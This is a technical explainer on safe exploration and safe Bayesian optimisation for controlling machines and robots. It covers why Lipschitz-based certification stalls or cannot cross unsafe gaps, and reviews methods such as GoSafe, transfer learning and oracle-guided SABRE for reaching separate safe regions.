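A seed must be safe by a large enough margin for expansion to begin. With L = 1 and both the step size and the tolerance at 0.5, a step needs a margin of at least 1. If the machine starts at 3.5, its margin is only 0.5, so it can't move in either direction, even though every setting from 0 to 4 is safe. If it starts at 3, expansion covers everything from 0 to 3.5.

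Extra constraints can only make the certified set smaller. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints, and its rule certifies a setting only if the measurements show that it meets every constraint. One constraint can therefore stop expansion even if the system never comes close to breaking it. Suppose the machine also has a temperature limit, with a margin of 1 at every setting. If the operators know only that this margin changes by at most 4 per unit, a step of 0.5 needs a margin of 2.5, so the machine never leaves its seed.

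The permitted set can even shrink when it must satisfy several constraints in a changing environment. In Shinde and colleagues' work, a robot arm may only take positions that are safe for every container on the table. The robot learns more about each container over time, but when the containers move, the set of positions that are safe for all of them can get smaller.

### A narrow passage

A tolerance that is too large excludes few safe settings near a real boundary, but it can exclude many elsewhere. Suppose the machine's margin falls to 0.3 at x = 3.7 and then rises by 1 per unit, so every setting up to the maximum of 10 is safe. The settings are 0.1 apart and L is 1.

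With a tolerance of 0.5, a step needs a margin of 0.6. The machine has that margin only up to 3.4, so expansion ends at 3.5 and misses everything from there to 10. With a tolerance of 0.1, a step needs a margin of only 0.2. The margin never falls below 0.3, so expansion continues through the passage to 10.

However, under SafeOpt's guarantee, a tolerance five times smaller needs at least 25 times as many measurements. Random disturbances can also limit how small the tolerance can be, as in Prajapat and colleagues' work.

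### How a small change can end expansion

Yang and colleagues tested their equilibrium procedure on three simulated tasks. It violated no constraints, but how much of the true maximum feasible zone it recovered varied greatly between tasks.

The simplest task is a double integrator, a point that moves along a line while a controller changes its velocity by up to 2 per step. Position and velocity are whole numbers, and the point must stay within 20 units of the centre with a speed of at most 15. At the start, the controller can predict the exact outcome only of gentle actions in states within a small radius of rest at the centre. Otherwise, it can predict each outcome to within 2 units.

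| Radius of the known region | L | Rounds | Share of the true zone recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 0.44% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the early stops to a constant, L, that is too large. The grid helps explain why the drop between 1.90 and 2.00 is so sudden. Two outcomes on it can be 0, 1, about 1.41 or 2 units apart, with nothing in between. If two state-action pairs are one unit apart, L values of 1.73 and 1.90 both rule out outcomes 2 units apart, while 2.00 allows them. With an L of 2.00, a known result therefore leaves up to 13 possible outcomes for a neighbouring pair, instead of 9.

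Four extra outcomes matter because each round of expansion depends on the one before. A pair can join the zone only if all its possible outcomes lead back into the zone, and the zone starts out tiny. A little more uncertainty excludes nearly all of the first candidates, and without them the controller has no data to certify the next ones. At L = 1.90 each round added less than at 1.73, but expansion never stalled, so it still recovered everything. The smaller known region fails for the same reason.

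Uncertainty outside the known region mattered much less on this task. When Yang and colleagues increased this uncertainty from 1 unit to 10, the procedure took 11 rounds instead of 3 but still recovered the whole zone.

On the second task, a pendulum, the procedure recovered 52.05% of the true zone. It may have missed the rest because the equilibrium itself is smaller than the true zone, or because the practical method kept outcomes that an exact calculation would have ruled out. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Raising L from 3 to 4 cut the result to 8.55%, and enlarging the known region raised it to 62.71%. On the third task, a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle, the procedure recovered 95.78% without any exactly known region. It started from the states furthest past the obstacle, which are easy to certify, and worked back.

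These are small systems on coarse grids, so the exact thresholds are weak evidence about other machines. But the results show that operators can't assume a slightly more cautious constant will give a slightly smaller permitted set.

### Telling an early stop from a true boundary

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause track two sets of behaviours. The pessimistic set contains the behaviours that the rule certifies using the lowest plausible margins, and the system may use only these. The optimistic set contains the behaviours that the rule might still certify if the margins equal the highest values the data allow, minus the tolerance.

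It is too soon to stop while the optimistic set is larger than the pessimistic set, because more measurements might extend the permitted set. Once the optimistic set contains nothing outside the pessimistic set, expansion has reached its limit under the current assumptions.

For the machine with L = 2, let the steps and the tolerance both be 0.5. Expansion has reached setting 3, where the data so far put the margin between 0.6 and 1.8. The low end certifies 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 units, which falls short of setting 3.5. The high end, less the tolerance, would certify 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 units, so 3.5 is in the optimistic set and setting 3 is worth measuring again. If more readings narrow the interval to between 0.8 and 1.2, the two distances become 0.4 and 0.35 units, both less than the 0.5 needed to reach setting 3.5. That setting then drops out of the optimistic set and expansion ends.

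Setting 3.5 is safe, with a margin of 0.5, and is outside the optimistic set only because the rule can't certify it. Turchetta and colleagues' description of everything outside that set as unsafe with high probability is therefore too strong. In this case the operators can work out that they have stopped early. The margin at 3 is at least 0.8, so every value up to 3.4 must be safe, but the machine has no setting between 3 and 3.4.

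The operators can also recompute both sets with finer steps, a smaller tolerance or a lower L, without trying anything new on the machine. If the optimistic set grows, the original choice may have caused the stop. (For L, this identifies the cause but doesn't justify using the lower value.)

A small margin at the edge is harder to interpret. A margin of 0.5 at setting 3.5 could come from either the machine whose safe settings end at 4 or the one with the narrow passage at 3.7. The operators can tell the two apart only by measuring more precisely and continuing in smaller steps.

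### Spending measurements where they help

Expansion can also end early because the operators run out of time or money for measurements. SafeMDP spends them on the whole edge of the permitted set, including parts that the task will never need. Turchetta and colleagues designed GoOSE (short for goal-oriented safe exploration) to avoid this:

1. An ordinary planner or optimiser, which needs no safety features of its own, picks a goal from the optimistic set.
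2. If the goal is also in the pessimistic set, the system goes there.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how much they would help, for example by the length of the route to the goal through each of them.
4. It finds the highest-ranked states that a measurement inside the permitted set might certify, and takes the most uncertain of those measurements.
5. It repeats this until it has certified the goal, or until the goal drops out of the optimistic set and the planner has to pick another.

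On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed about 40% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to the goal. On real terrain data from 16 places on Mars, it needed 30% as many. Another method, SEO, had a much lower exploration cost, but it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path when one exists.

This doesn't make GoOSE less safe, because it certifies states by the same kind of rule. In the worst case it has to explore everything, and its guarantee allows for that. But it can't get past the expansion limit, so it doesn't help when the steps are too coarse or L is too high. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, which used fixed-width confidence intervals and no Lipschitz constant.

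*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) addresses a system that pursues reward so exclusively that it never takes the measurements that would widen its permitted set. The method considers only policies whose expected cost stays under a limit in every plausible model of the environment. Among these, it first picks the policy expected to pass through the least understood situations, then, in a second phase, the one predicted to earn the most reward.

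ActSafe with a Gaussian process model had no safety violations in ten episodes on each of two small balancing tasks. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty violated the constraints but ended with a higher reward. On three navigation tasks with camera images and rare rewards, a neural-network version of ActSafe earned far more reward than a version that optimised only for reward, and exceeded the safety limit once.

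The neural-network version began by collecting data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Those steps made up less than 5% of the data, and As and colleagues compare them to practice under supervision, but someone still has to make them safe by other means. The cost limit also applies only on average.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) criticises methods that expand the permitted behaviour before pursuing the task, because the system spends effort on behaviour unrelated to its task and may perform arbitrarily badly in the meantime. The paper's method adds an exploration bonus to the task's reward, so the system expands its permitted behaviour while pursuing the task.

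Computing time can also limit expansion. With a Gaussian process, it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within some radius of each state. Its algorithm, COLSAFE-MDP, can add a new measurement in constant time.

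Averaging readings from nearby states can introduce an error of up to L times the radius, and taking more readings doesn't remove it. With L = 1 and a radius of 0.25, the confidence interval can never be narrower than 0.5, so the system isn't guaranteed to find a way through the narrow passage. A smaller radius would reduce this error, but each average would then include fewer readings, so the system would have to take more.

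On Martian terrain data, COLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report that COLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states. That figure is doubtful, because the reported total of 1,979 is more than the 1,600 squares on the map, about a sixth of which are unsafe. The other method also stopped once further expansion no longer seemed useful for its task, so its smaller set was partly intended.

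### Remedies that weaken the guarantee

Finer steps and smaller tolerances cost time but leave the guarantee intact. Some other remedies make the guarantee itself weaker.

Yang and colleagues advise operators who don't know L to start with an overestimate and lower it until the procedure finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. This would work on the double integrator, because expansion succeeds at 1.90, which is above the true value of 1.73. On another system, the first value that lets expansion start might already be too low, and the operators would get no warning from the procedure that its certificates were invalid. Yang and colleagues also suggest estimating L from the steepest slopes in existing data, which helps only if the data include the places where the system changes fastest.

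Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm of the unknown function instead of guessing it. In their example the true norm was 5. With a guess of 25, SafeOpt explored too cautiously to find the best setting in the time allowed, and with a guess of 1 it tried unsafe settings. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and uses their norms to set a limit.

It also calculates separate limits for small regions around the measurements. This helps because functions often change fastest where they are unsafe. In one example, a system is stable when a parameter is 0.9999 and unstable when it is 1.0001. A limit for the whole range has to allow for that jump, but a limit for a region well inside the safe settings does not.

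The new method found the best setting in the example without trying an unsafe one, and it tuned a real Furuta pendulum for 30 rounds using only safe experiments. But it assumes that the true norm is a typical draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Even then, the paper's settings allow a 10% chance that the estimated limit is too low and a further 1% chance that the confidence intervals fail. The method therefore guarantees a safe run with about 89% probability, compared with 99% for SafeOpt with a valid limit. In a test on 200 functions, the estimated limit was too low for only two.

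Shinde and colleagues offer the most direct way to trade safety for progress. When their robot gets stuck, the algorithm can lower the confidence width β by 1% at a time, down to a chosen minimum. About 40 such cuts take β from 3 to 2. If the model is right, the chance that the true safety value at a given point is worse than the interval allows then rises from about 0.1% to 2.3%. They suggest the system could report the change before the robot moves, so that the user can decide whether reaching the goal is worth the extra risk.

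## Safe regions that stepwise expansion cannot reach

Suppose a machine starts at setting 0, and its margin is 4 − x for settings up to 5 and x − 6 after that. Settings from 0 to 4 and from 6 upwards are safe, but those between 4 and 6 are not. The margin changes by 1 per unit, so the lowest valid Lipschitz constant is L = 1.

Even with this ideal constant and exact readings, expansion ends at 4. A reading at setting s shows a margin of 4 − s, which certifies settings up to s + (4 − s) = 4, whatever s is. A larger L or an allowance for error only shortens the certified range. More precise measurements don't help here because the margin falls to −1, whereas in the narrow passage at 3.7 it stayed above zero, so they got the machine through. If the operators had started at setting 10, their first reading would have certified everything from 6 to 14, and they could never have reached 4.

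### Why certified steps can't cross a gap

The same limit applies with any number of parameters and any shape of safe region. The proof requires a convex space, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a Lipschitz constant L that holds everywhere in that space.

1. The operators measure a permitted point s and find that its margin is at least m − e. The basic rule certifies every point within (m − e) / L of s. These points form a ball around s.
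2. Because L is valid, the margin can't fall below zero within that distance. Every point in the ball is therefore safe, including those the system never visits.
3. Take any point x in the ball and draw the straight line from s to x. The line stays in the space, and no point on it is further from s than x is. The whole line therefore lies in the ball, so it is safe.
4. If the operators then measure x and certify a new ball around it, a safe line leads from x to every point in the new ball.
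5. Joining these lines gives a safe path from the seed to every point that the rule ever certifies.

The rule can't certify any part of a separate safe region, because no safe path leads there from the seed. The proof holds whichever permitted points the operators measure, so choosing expanders better would not help. It also covers a machine that offers only some of the settings, as long as L holds for the values in between.

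Even where a safe path exists, of course, expansion can still stop early.

### Two machines that produce the same data

A cleverer rule couldn't get across either, for the same reason that no algorithm could tell apart the two carts with identical results at positions 0 to 6. A second machine could have a margin of 4 − x at every setting. L = 1 is valid for both machines, and their margins are the same up to setting 5. At setting 7, the first machine's margin is 1 and the second's is −3.

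As long as a method stays between 0 and 4, it gets the same readings from both machines, or the same probability of each reading if there are random errors. Its next choice depends only on those readings, so if it would go to 7 on the first machine, it would also go to 7 on the second and violate the constraint. A method that is certain to be safe on both machines must therefore stay between 0 and 4 on both, even though 7 is safe on the first.

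Accepting a small risk of violating the constraint changes little. Until the method leaves the range from 0 to 4, it has no evidence about which machine it is running on, so it is equally likely to leave on both. On the second machine, leaving always violates the constraint. If the operators accept a 1% chance of a violation over the whole run, the method can therefore leave the range in at most 1% of runs on the first machine too.

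*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) uses this kind of argument to calculate how much reward a safe method must give up. It considers a safe set where even knowing every value inside it exactly would not prove that any action outside it is safe. If the best action in the set earns at least c less per round than the best safe action overall, any safe method loses at least c every round. Learning normally reduces such losses over time, but it can't here. If setting 8 would earn $5 a day more than any setting up to 4, the owner of the first machine loses $1,825 a year for as long as the machine runs.

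### Which assumptions could fail

If L is too small, expansion may cross a gap by accident. With L = 0.5, the reading of 4 at setting 0 certifies everything up to 8, so the machine might go straight to 7 and be safe, but the same certificate would also have let it go to 5, which is in the unsafe gap.

Stepwise expansion can legitimately cross an unsafe region if the space isn't convex. Suppose a fan resonates dangerously at speeds between 4 and 6, so the manufacturer has removed those speeds. If the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of speed among the remaining speeds, a margin of 3 at speed 4 is enough to certify speeds from 6 to 7. The operators would need a good reason to believe that this bound holds across the missing speeds.

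Adding a dimension can also connect separate safe regions. Suppose the first machine has a second dial, y, which runs from 0 to 2 and adds its value to the margin. At y = 2, the lowest margin at any x is 1. The operators can then reach the second safe region, which they could not do with y fixed at 0, by raising y in certified steps, moving x past 6 and lowering y again.

The argument about two machines fails if the operators can rule out the second machine. For example, they might know from the design that the margin is the distance between x and some unknown number, minus 1. If they then measure margins of exactly 4 at setting 0 and 3 at setting 1, the unknown number must be 5, so they can certify every setting from 6 upwards without trying any of them.

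The connectedness proof also assumes that the operators are extrapolating the margin. Yang and colleagues instead study systems with a known constraint and unknown motion, and evidence about motion can extend across a gap between safe regions. Suppose a shaft may pass briefly through speeds between 5 and 6 but must not end a minute at one of them. The operators know that over a minute, the difference in speed between any two runs shrinks to at most a fifth of what it was. In one test, the shaft starts at speed 2 and ends the minute at 2. A shaft that starts at 8 must then end the minute within 1.2 of 2, and it will stay near 2 after that. The operators can therefore certify 8 as a safe starting speed from this test, even though the forbidden speeds lie between 2 and 8.

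Yang and colleagues' condition for expansion allows the new part of a zone to be disconnected from the old part. But they expect exploration in practice to grow through the zone's boundary and probably end in the connected part where it began. They say reaching another part would require restarting exploration there. Their theory lets operators start the system in any state, so the remaining obstacle is certifying the other part.

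Both impossibility arguments also assume that any trial in the gap counts as a violation. They therefore don't cover methods such as GoSafe, which relies on being able to interrupt a trial before it does harm.

### The limit for Gaussian processes

The proof about balls doesn't apply to the versions of SafeOpt that drop L, but *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit.

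Correlation fades with distance under the usual kernels, so the model's predictions far from all the data revert to its prior. The prior is normally too uncertain to certify anything as safe.

Theorem 4.2 of the paper puts a number on "far". Suppose the model starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The operators take N readings with a noise variance of σ², and the average square of the readings is at most 1. Now consider a setting whose correlation with every measured setting is at most ρ, where ρ is smaller than σ/√N. The predicted margin there is at most Nρ/σ², and its variance is at least 1 − Nρ²/σ². If a setting is safe when its margin is at least T, the model can therefore give this one a probability of being safe of at most

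Φ((Nρ/σ² − T) / √(1 − Nρ²/σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. As ρ approaches zero, this limit approaches Φ(−T), which is 50% when T is zero.

Li and colleagues work through an example with 10 readings, a noise variance of 0.01 and T = 0. The method requires a probability of Φ(2), or about 97.7%, that a point is safe. When a point's correlation with the data is ρ = 0.002, its predicted margin is at most 10 × 0.002 / 0.01 = 2 and its variance is still almost 1, so its probability of being safe is at most about 97.7%. With the kernel they fitted to the data, the correlation falls to 0.002 at a distance of about 0.563, so the method can't certify any point further than that from its data. The two safe regions are more than 0.7 apart, so it can't reach the second one.

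However, the distance of 0.563 applies only to 10 readings. With 100 readings and the same kernel and noise, ρ would have to be 0.0002 and the distance would grow to about 0.72, so the theorem alone might no longer rule out the second region.

In practice, the reach is much shorter, because the theorem covers the worst case, in which every reading adds independent evidence, while readings taken close together mostly repeat one another. If all 10 readings came from one setting and equalled 1, the predicted margin at a correlation of 0.002 would be about 0.002 instead of 2. In Li and colleagues' simulation, further measurements in the first region barely changed the certified set.

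The theorem doesn't rule out crossing small gaps. On one artificial problem with safe regions of many sizes, the standard method explored an average of 1.29 regions per run.

It also excludes kernels whose correlation doesn't fade with distance. Under a cosine kernel, for example, settings a full period apart are perfectly correlated, so a reading in one safe region can certify the matching point in the next. This is justified only if the margin actually repeats with that period.

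A very low threshold also removes the limit, but without evidence that the settings are safe. If any margin above −3 counts as safe and the method subtracts only two standard deviations, the model certifies every setting before the first measurement.

### A better setting on the far side

Combustion in a gas turbine can set off pressure oscillations strong enough to damage it. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) used SafeOpt to tune controllers that suppress these oscillations. They first demonstrated it on two artificial problems, each with a single setting and a score to minimise.

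In the first problem, the safe settings formed one connected range. SafeOpt started near a setting that was better than its neighbours but not the best available. After about 20 measurements, it had passed through worse settings and reached the area around the best one.

The second problem used the same score over a wider range of settings, from 0 to 16, but only those from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe. SafeOpt safely found the best setting in the first interval, but after 30 iterations it had not reached the second, which contained the best setting overall, 14. According to the paper's formula, the score (lower is better) is about 101 at the best setting in the first interval and about −155 at 14. SafeOpt can cross a range of safe settings that perform poorly, but not a wide range of unsafe ones.

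Dharmaputra and colleagues say SafeOpt could have found the best setting if its seed had included settings near 14. They warn that the same problem could occur in a real experiment, though an artificial function can't show how often.

### Separate groups of safe policies

When expansion is over policies, two policies are close if they choose similar actions in every state. Safe policies can then form separate groups even if the safe states are all connected.

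Suppose a drone has to leave its base and return within a fixed time. It can safely fly out and back on either side of a pole, or fly a full circuit around it. But if its operators changed an out-and-back trip into a circuit in small steps, one of the intermediate trips would hit the pole. Prajapat and colleagues, whose method also requires a return to a safe set, limit their completeness result to connected policies for this reason. Discovering disconnected policies, they say, would require running policies that may be unsafe.

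The same restriction appears in the main guarantee of Vignola and colleagues. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Before the first run, it draws many random models of how the system might move from a Gaussian process.
2. Before each run, it adjusts any model that falls outside the confidence intervals from the data so far, moving its predictions to the nearest value inside.
3. It allows only policies whose expected cost is below the limit by a fixed buffer in every one of these models.
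4. Among the allowed policies that should pass through enough uncertain situations, it runs the one with the highest predicted reward and adds the new data.
5. When no allowed policy is uncertain enough, it stops exploring and returns the allowed policy with the highest predicted reward.

With enough random models, at least one is probably very close to the truth, and the buffer covers the remaining difference. For example, if the limit is 6 and the buffer is 0.5, an allowed policy has an expected cost of at most 5.5 in the close model and therefore at most 6 in reality. The operators don't have to know which model is close.

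The theory can require millions of models. Suppose there are two state variables, the norm limit is 3, and a random function has a 13.5% chance of being as close to zero as the method requires. SBSRL would then need about 2 million models to be 99% sure of including a close one. The simulated experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In five runs of each task, it achieved near-optimal rewards and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The main tests used a faster sampling method that the theory doesn't cover.

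Vignola and colleagues also tested a version with five neural networks on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre obstacle. It started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes each, it improved on that policy and kept the average safety penalty within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. The theorems don't apply to this version either.

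When the theory applies, SBSRL keeps the expected cost within the limit in every run and stops after a finite number of runs, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The reward of its final policy is then within ε of the best reward among policies that meet two conditions. Each policy's expected cost must be below the limit by at least a margin ξ, which must be larger than ε plus the buffer. Each must also be connected to a policy certified before learning began by a continuous path of policies that keep the same margin.

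The proof needs the path because it compares two almost identical policies on that path, one that passes the safety test and one that fails. Suppose SBSRL has stopped, but a policy in this group still fails. The path from that policy to one that passes must contain such a pair. SBSRL stopped because every policy that passes has little uncertainty left, so the failing policy in the pair, which is almost identical to a passing one, must have little uncertainty too. Its predicted cost must then be close to its true cost, which is low enough to pass. This contradicts the assumption that it fails, so every policy in the group passes.

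A smaller ξ can join groups that would otherwise be separate. Suppose the cost limit is 6, and the highest expected cost on the best path between two groups of good policies is 5.7. The groups are separate with ξ = 0.5, which only allows policies up to 5.5, but joined with ξ = 0.2, which allows policies up to 5.8. If the highest expected cost on the path were 6.3, no value of ξ would join them. A smaller ξ also requires a smaller ε, a smaller buffer or both. Halving ε at least quadruples the bound on the number of runs, and a smaller buffer requires more random models.

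Vignola and colleagues write that safe updates can identify only the connected group, but their theorem doesn't prove this. SBSRL can test any policy against its models, including policies in other groups, and data from one policy can show what another would do in the same states. After enough trips out and back on both sides of the pole, the drone's operators might have a model that is accurate along the whole circuit. If so, they could certify the circuit without flying any of the policies in between.

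## Ways of reaching a separate safe region

Readings from one safe region can't show whether another exists, so better statistics alone won't get a system there. Tokmak and colleagues prove only that their scenario method finds the best setting reachable from its seed. The method in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* also tries only settings it has already certified. To reach a separate region, operators need data from another system, a way to interrupt trials, somebody else's judgement, or a tolerance for failures.

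### Data from a related system

Take the machine that is safe at settings from 0 to 4 and from 6 upwards. Its owner has run it only in the lower range, but has years of records from an older machine of the same model, which ran at setting 8 with a margin of 2.

The transfer method of Li and colleagues treats such records as evidence and models both machines with a single Gaussian process. In the main version, the new machine's margin is the sum of two unknown functions, the old machine's margin and the difference between the two margins. Where the old machine has plenty of readings, only the difference is uncertain.

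Suppose the model predicts a difference of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6. It then predicts a margin of 2 at setting 8, and the value two standard deviations lower is 0.8, so the owner may try that setting. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the lower value would be −0.4, and the machine would have to stay in the first region. After a good reading at 8, the owner can continue stepwise expansion from there.

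The old data can come from a simulator, where unsafe settings do no damage. Otherwise, somebody must already have run a similar system in the second region. The experiments used 100 to 500 readings from the related system.

Li and colleagues counted how many separate safe regions each method reached on three artificial problems. The standard method used no data from the related system. A meta-learning method used that data only to choose the model's parameters in advance.

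| Method | One setting | Two settings | Branin test function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, main version | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Transfer, all parameters refitted each time | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Transfer, more flexible link between systems | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learning | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Standard | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1 |

Unlike the other methods, the transfer methods usually crossed the gap. Even so, an average of 1.79 means at least a fifth of the runs never left the first region. Li and colleagues suggest that meta-learning may have done badly because it had only one related system to learn from.

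These problems favoured transfer because the researchers kept only those in which every safe region of the new system overlapped with safe territory in the old one, so the old system was always a useful guide. Outside these artificial problems, there is no clear evidence that transfer crossed a gap between safe regions. On the semi-simulated engine problem, both methods eventually covered the whole safe area, though transfer needed fewer measurements. On a harder problem with data from two real engines, 6.4% of the measurements made by the main version of transfer were unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the standard method. Both had aimed for at most about 2.3%.

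If the old and new systems are unrelated, the flexible version can learn this and perform about as well as the standard method. The main version always adds the old margin to the new one, so it can't exclude the old data and may fit the new system poorly.

The problem is worse if the two machines agree in the first region and differ in the second. Suppose the new machine's margin is 4 − x at every setting x. Its readings between 0 and 4 match the old machine's exactly, so a model fitted to them puts the difference near zero everywhere. The model then certifies setting 8 as safe, although the true margin there is −4. More readings from the first region would only reduce the model's uncertainty about this wrong prediction.

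### Trials that operators can interrupt

SafeOpt ignores what happens during a trial, but many trials take time, and a pole usually leans before it falls. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use that time to intervene. Their algorithm has three stages, and at each step it uses the earliest one that can still make progress:

1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller's settings, always from the normal starting state.
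2. It also varies the starting state, but tries only certified pairs of setting and starting state. This shows which settings keep the system safe from which states, so they can serve as backups there.
3. It tries settings that it has not certified, from a starting state that has a backup. If the system reaches the border of the region where backups work, a backup takes over.

If a trial in the third stage finishes without an interruption, the new setting is safe, and the algorithm goes back to the first two stages to expand around it. If a backup had to take over, the setting may still be safe, so the algorithm can retry it later, when backups cover more states.

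#### How starting states can join two regions

The second stage can sometimes connect safe regions by itself. The starting state then joins them, as the second dial did in the two-region machine. Suppose the settings between 0 and 8 are unsafe when the machine starts with a disturbance, but every setting is safe when it starts from rest. The operators may then be able to move from 0 to 8 in certified steps by starting the machine from rest each time.

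A safe path between the two regions exists in the larger space of settings and starting states. They looked separate only because the operators had always started the machine the same way.

The third stage doesn't need a safe path. It avoids the problem of two machines with identical data because the operators get new data during the trial, before anything has gone wrong. They could test setting 7 on both machines and let the backup take over on the one where that setting is unsafe.

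#### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, GoSafe never violates the constraint. This guarantee requires SafeOpt's assumptions, a valid Lipschitz constant for the starting state, and continuous monitoring of the full state. It also requires that what happens after a backup takes over depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there. The method doesn't help if an action does its damage immediately. For example, the invoice agent's operators can't interrupt a payment that has already gone to a fraudster.

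GoSafe can also miss safe settings. Suppose a pole may lean up to 90 degrees, but the known backups can recover it only from leans of up to 30 degrees. A controller that lets the pole swing to 40 degrees and then balances it is safe, but a backup will always interrupt it. GoSafe is therefore guaranteed to find a nearly optimal setting only if a run with the best setting never touches the border of the largest region that GoSafe can cover with backups.

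Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two controller parameters. The algorithm began its global search after 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. Backups interrupted most of the global search trials, but the algorithm eventually found a second safe region, and the pendulum didn't fall in any of several runs. The best controller there was only slightly better than the best one in the first region, despite more than 100 extra trials. The researchers fixed the confidence width at 3, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

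#### Backups from ordinary runs

The second stage needs a grid over the states, which becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grid by storing every state measured during a safe run, with the setting used in that run as a backup for each state. The run was safe from each of those states onward, so the same setting should be safe if the system reaches one of them again.

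During a global trial, the system may continue only if at least one stored state is close enough. For a single constraint, the test is

l ≥ L(d + Ξ).

Here l is the lowest plausible margin of the stored setting, d is the distance from the present state to the stored one, and Ξ is the furthest the system can move before the next measurement. L is the Lipschitz constant for states. If l = 3, L = 2 and Ξ = 0.5, the stored state must be within 1 unit of the present state. The computer only has to calculate distances during the trial, so it can run the test many times a second.

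GoSafeOpt has the same kind of safety guarantee as GoSafe. Its main optimality theorem guarantees a nearly optimal setting if, at some point, the certified set includes settings from which stepwise expansion could reach the optimum. This is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that global search has already found a way into the right region. A separate lemma gives further conditions under which the algorithm can find the optimum.

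The experiments are more encouraging. On a simulated robot arm with six state variables, GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region within 200 trials. Its best controller was almost as good as the best from a grid search, while SafeOpt barely improved on its seed. About one GoSafeOpt trial in a thousand was unsafe, compared with none for SafeOpt. All of these failures happened during stepwise expansion, so interrupted trials weren't the cause.

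The researchers then tuned a controller for a real arm that had to follow a path near a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, their method never violated the constraint and found a better controller than a version of SafeOpt did. But they couldn't show that the better controller lay in a separate region. They also used a simulator and careful preliminary tests to choose the method's constants, and they concede that its assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

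### A second seed or a second opinion

The simplest way to cross a gap is for an expert to name a safe setting on the other side. If an engineer vouches for setting 10 on the two-region machine, the operators can start with both 0 and 10 in the seed. SafeOpt needs no changes, because its seed can contain any number of safe settings and it will expand around each one.

The engineer has to be right about only one setting, but that setting needs enough margin for expansion to begin. If the engineer is wrong, the first trial there violates the constraint. Each separate region needs its own seed, and the engineer can't supply one for an unknown region.

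Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, get more out of the expert by asking questions as they go. Their algorithm, SABRE, relies on an oracle, such as a human reviewer, that says whether an action is safe in a given state. It consults the oracle only between runs, and only about states that the system has already observed. It also needs one policy that is known to be safe and a set of candidate safety rules that includes the true one. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

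1. It discards every rule that contradicts an answer from the oracle.
2. It permits a policy only if all the remaining rules classify every action the policy might take as safe. The known safe policy is always permitted.
3. It trains a permitted policy to visit states where the remaining rules disagree about an action.
4. It runs that policy and asks the oracle about the disputed actions in the states it visited.

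(The full algorithm updates the permitted policies only after several rounds of questions, which makes the proof easier.)

If the assumptions hold, SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action. With high probability, its final policy is also close to the best safe policy, even if no continuous path of safe policies connects that policy to the starting one. It can reach such a policy because it extends policies one action at a time. Once the oracle has settled which first actions are safe, the system can take any of them, see where it leads, and ask about the second action.

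With SABRE, for example, the drone could learn its full circuit around the pole by asking about each next move along the way.

SABRE still can't reach a state if every route to it includes an unsafe action. The gap in the two-region machine is easier to cross because choosing setting 8 is an action in a state the operators already know, so they can ask about it without passing through settings 4 to 6.

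A yes-or-no answer from the oracle contains much less information than a margin. If the oracle says that setting 2 is safe and setting 8 is not, the operators learn little about the settings in between, whereas two margins might certify some of them. The oracle may therefore have to answer many questions, although under the theory's assumptions the number grows only slowly as the required accuracy increases.

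On a small simulated task with four actions and runs of five steps, SABRE took no unsafe actions over five repetitions of 7,000 runs and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It queried the oracle about roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learning algorithm found a similarly good policy but took many unsafe actions.

The researchers designed this task so that the true safety rule was among the candidates. Bennett and colleagues call this requirement a major limitation, because the safety guarantee fails if the true rule is missing. A wrong answer from the oracle would also break the guarantee, because the algorithm would discard the true rule.

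### Accepting some violations

Operators who can tolerate a few failures can search much faster by simply trying distant settings. Both GoSafe papers include a comparison with expected improvement with constraints (EIC), an optimiser that discourages risky trials but does not forbid them. On the Furuta pendulum, EIC found a controller about as good as GoSafe's after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another. It had 10 failures in the first run and 7 in the second. On a simulated robot arm, it performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials, while GoSafeOpt had none.

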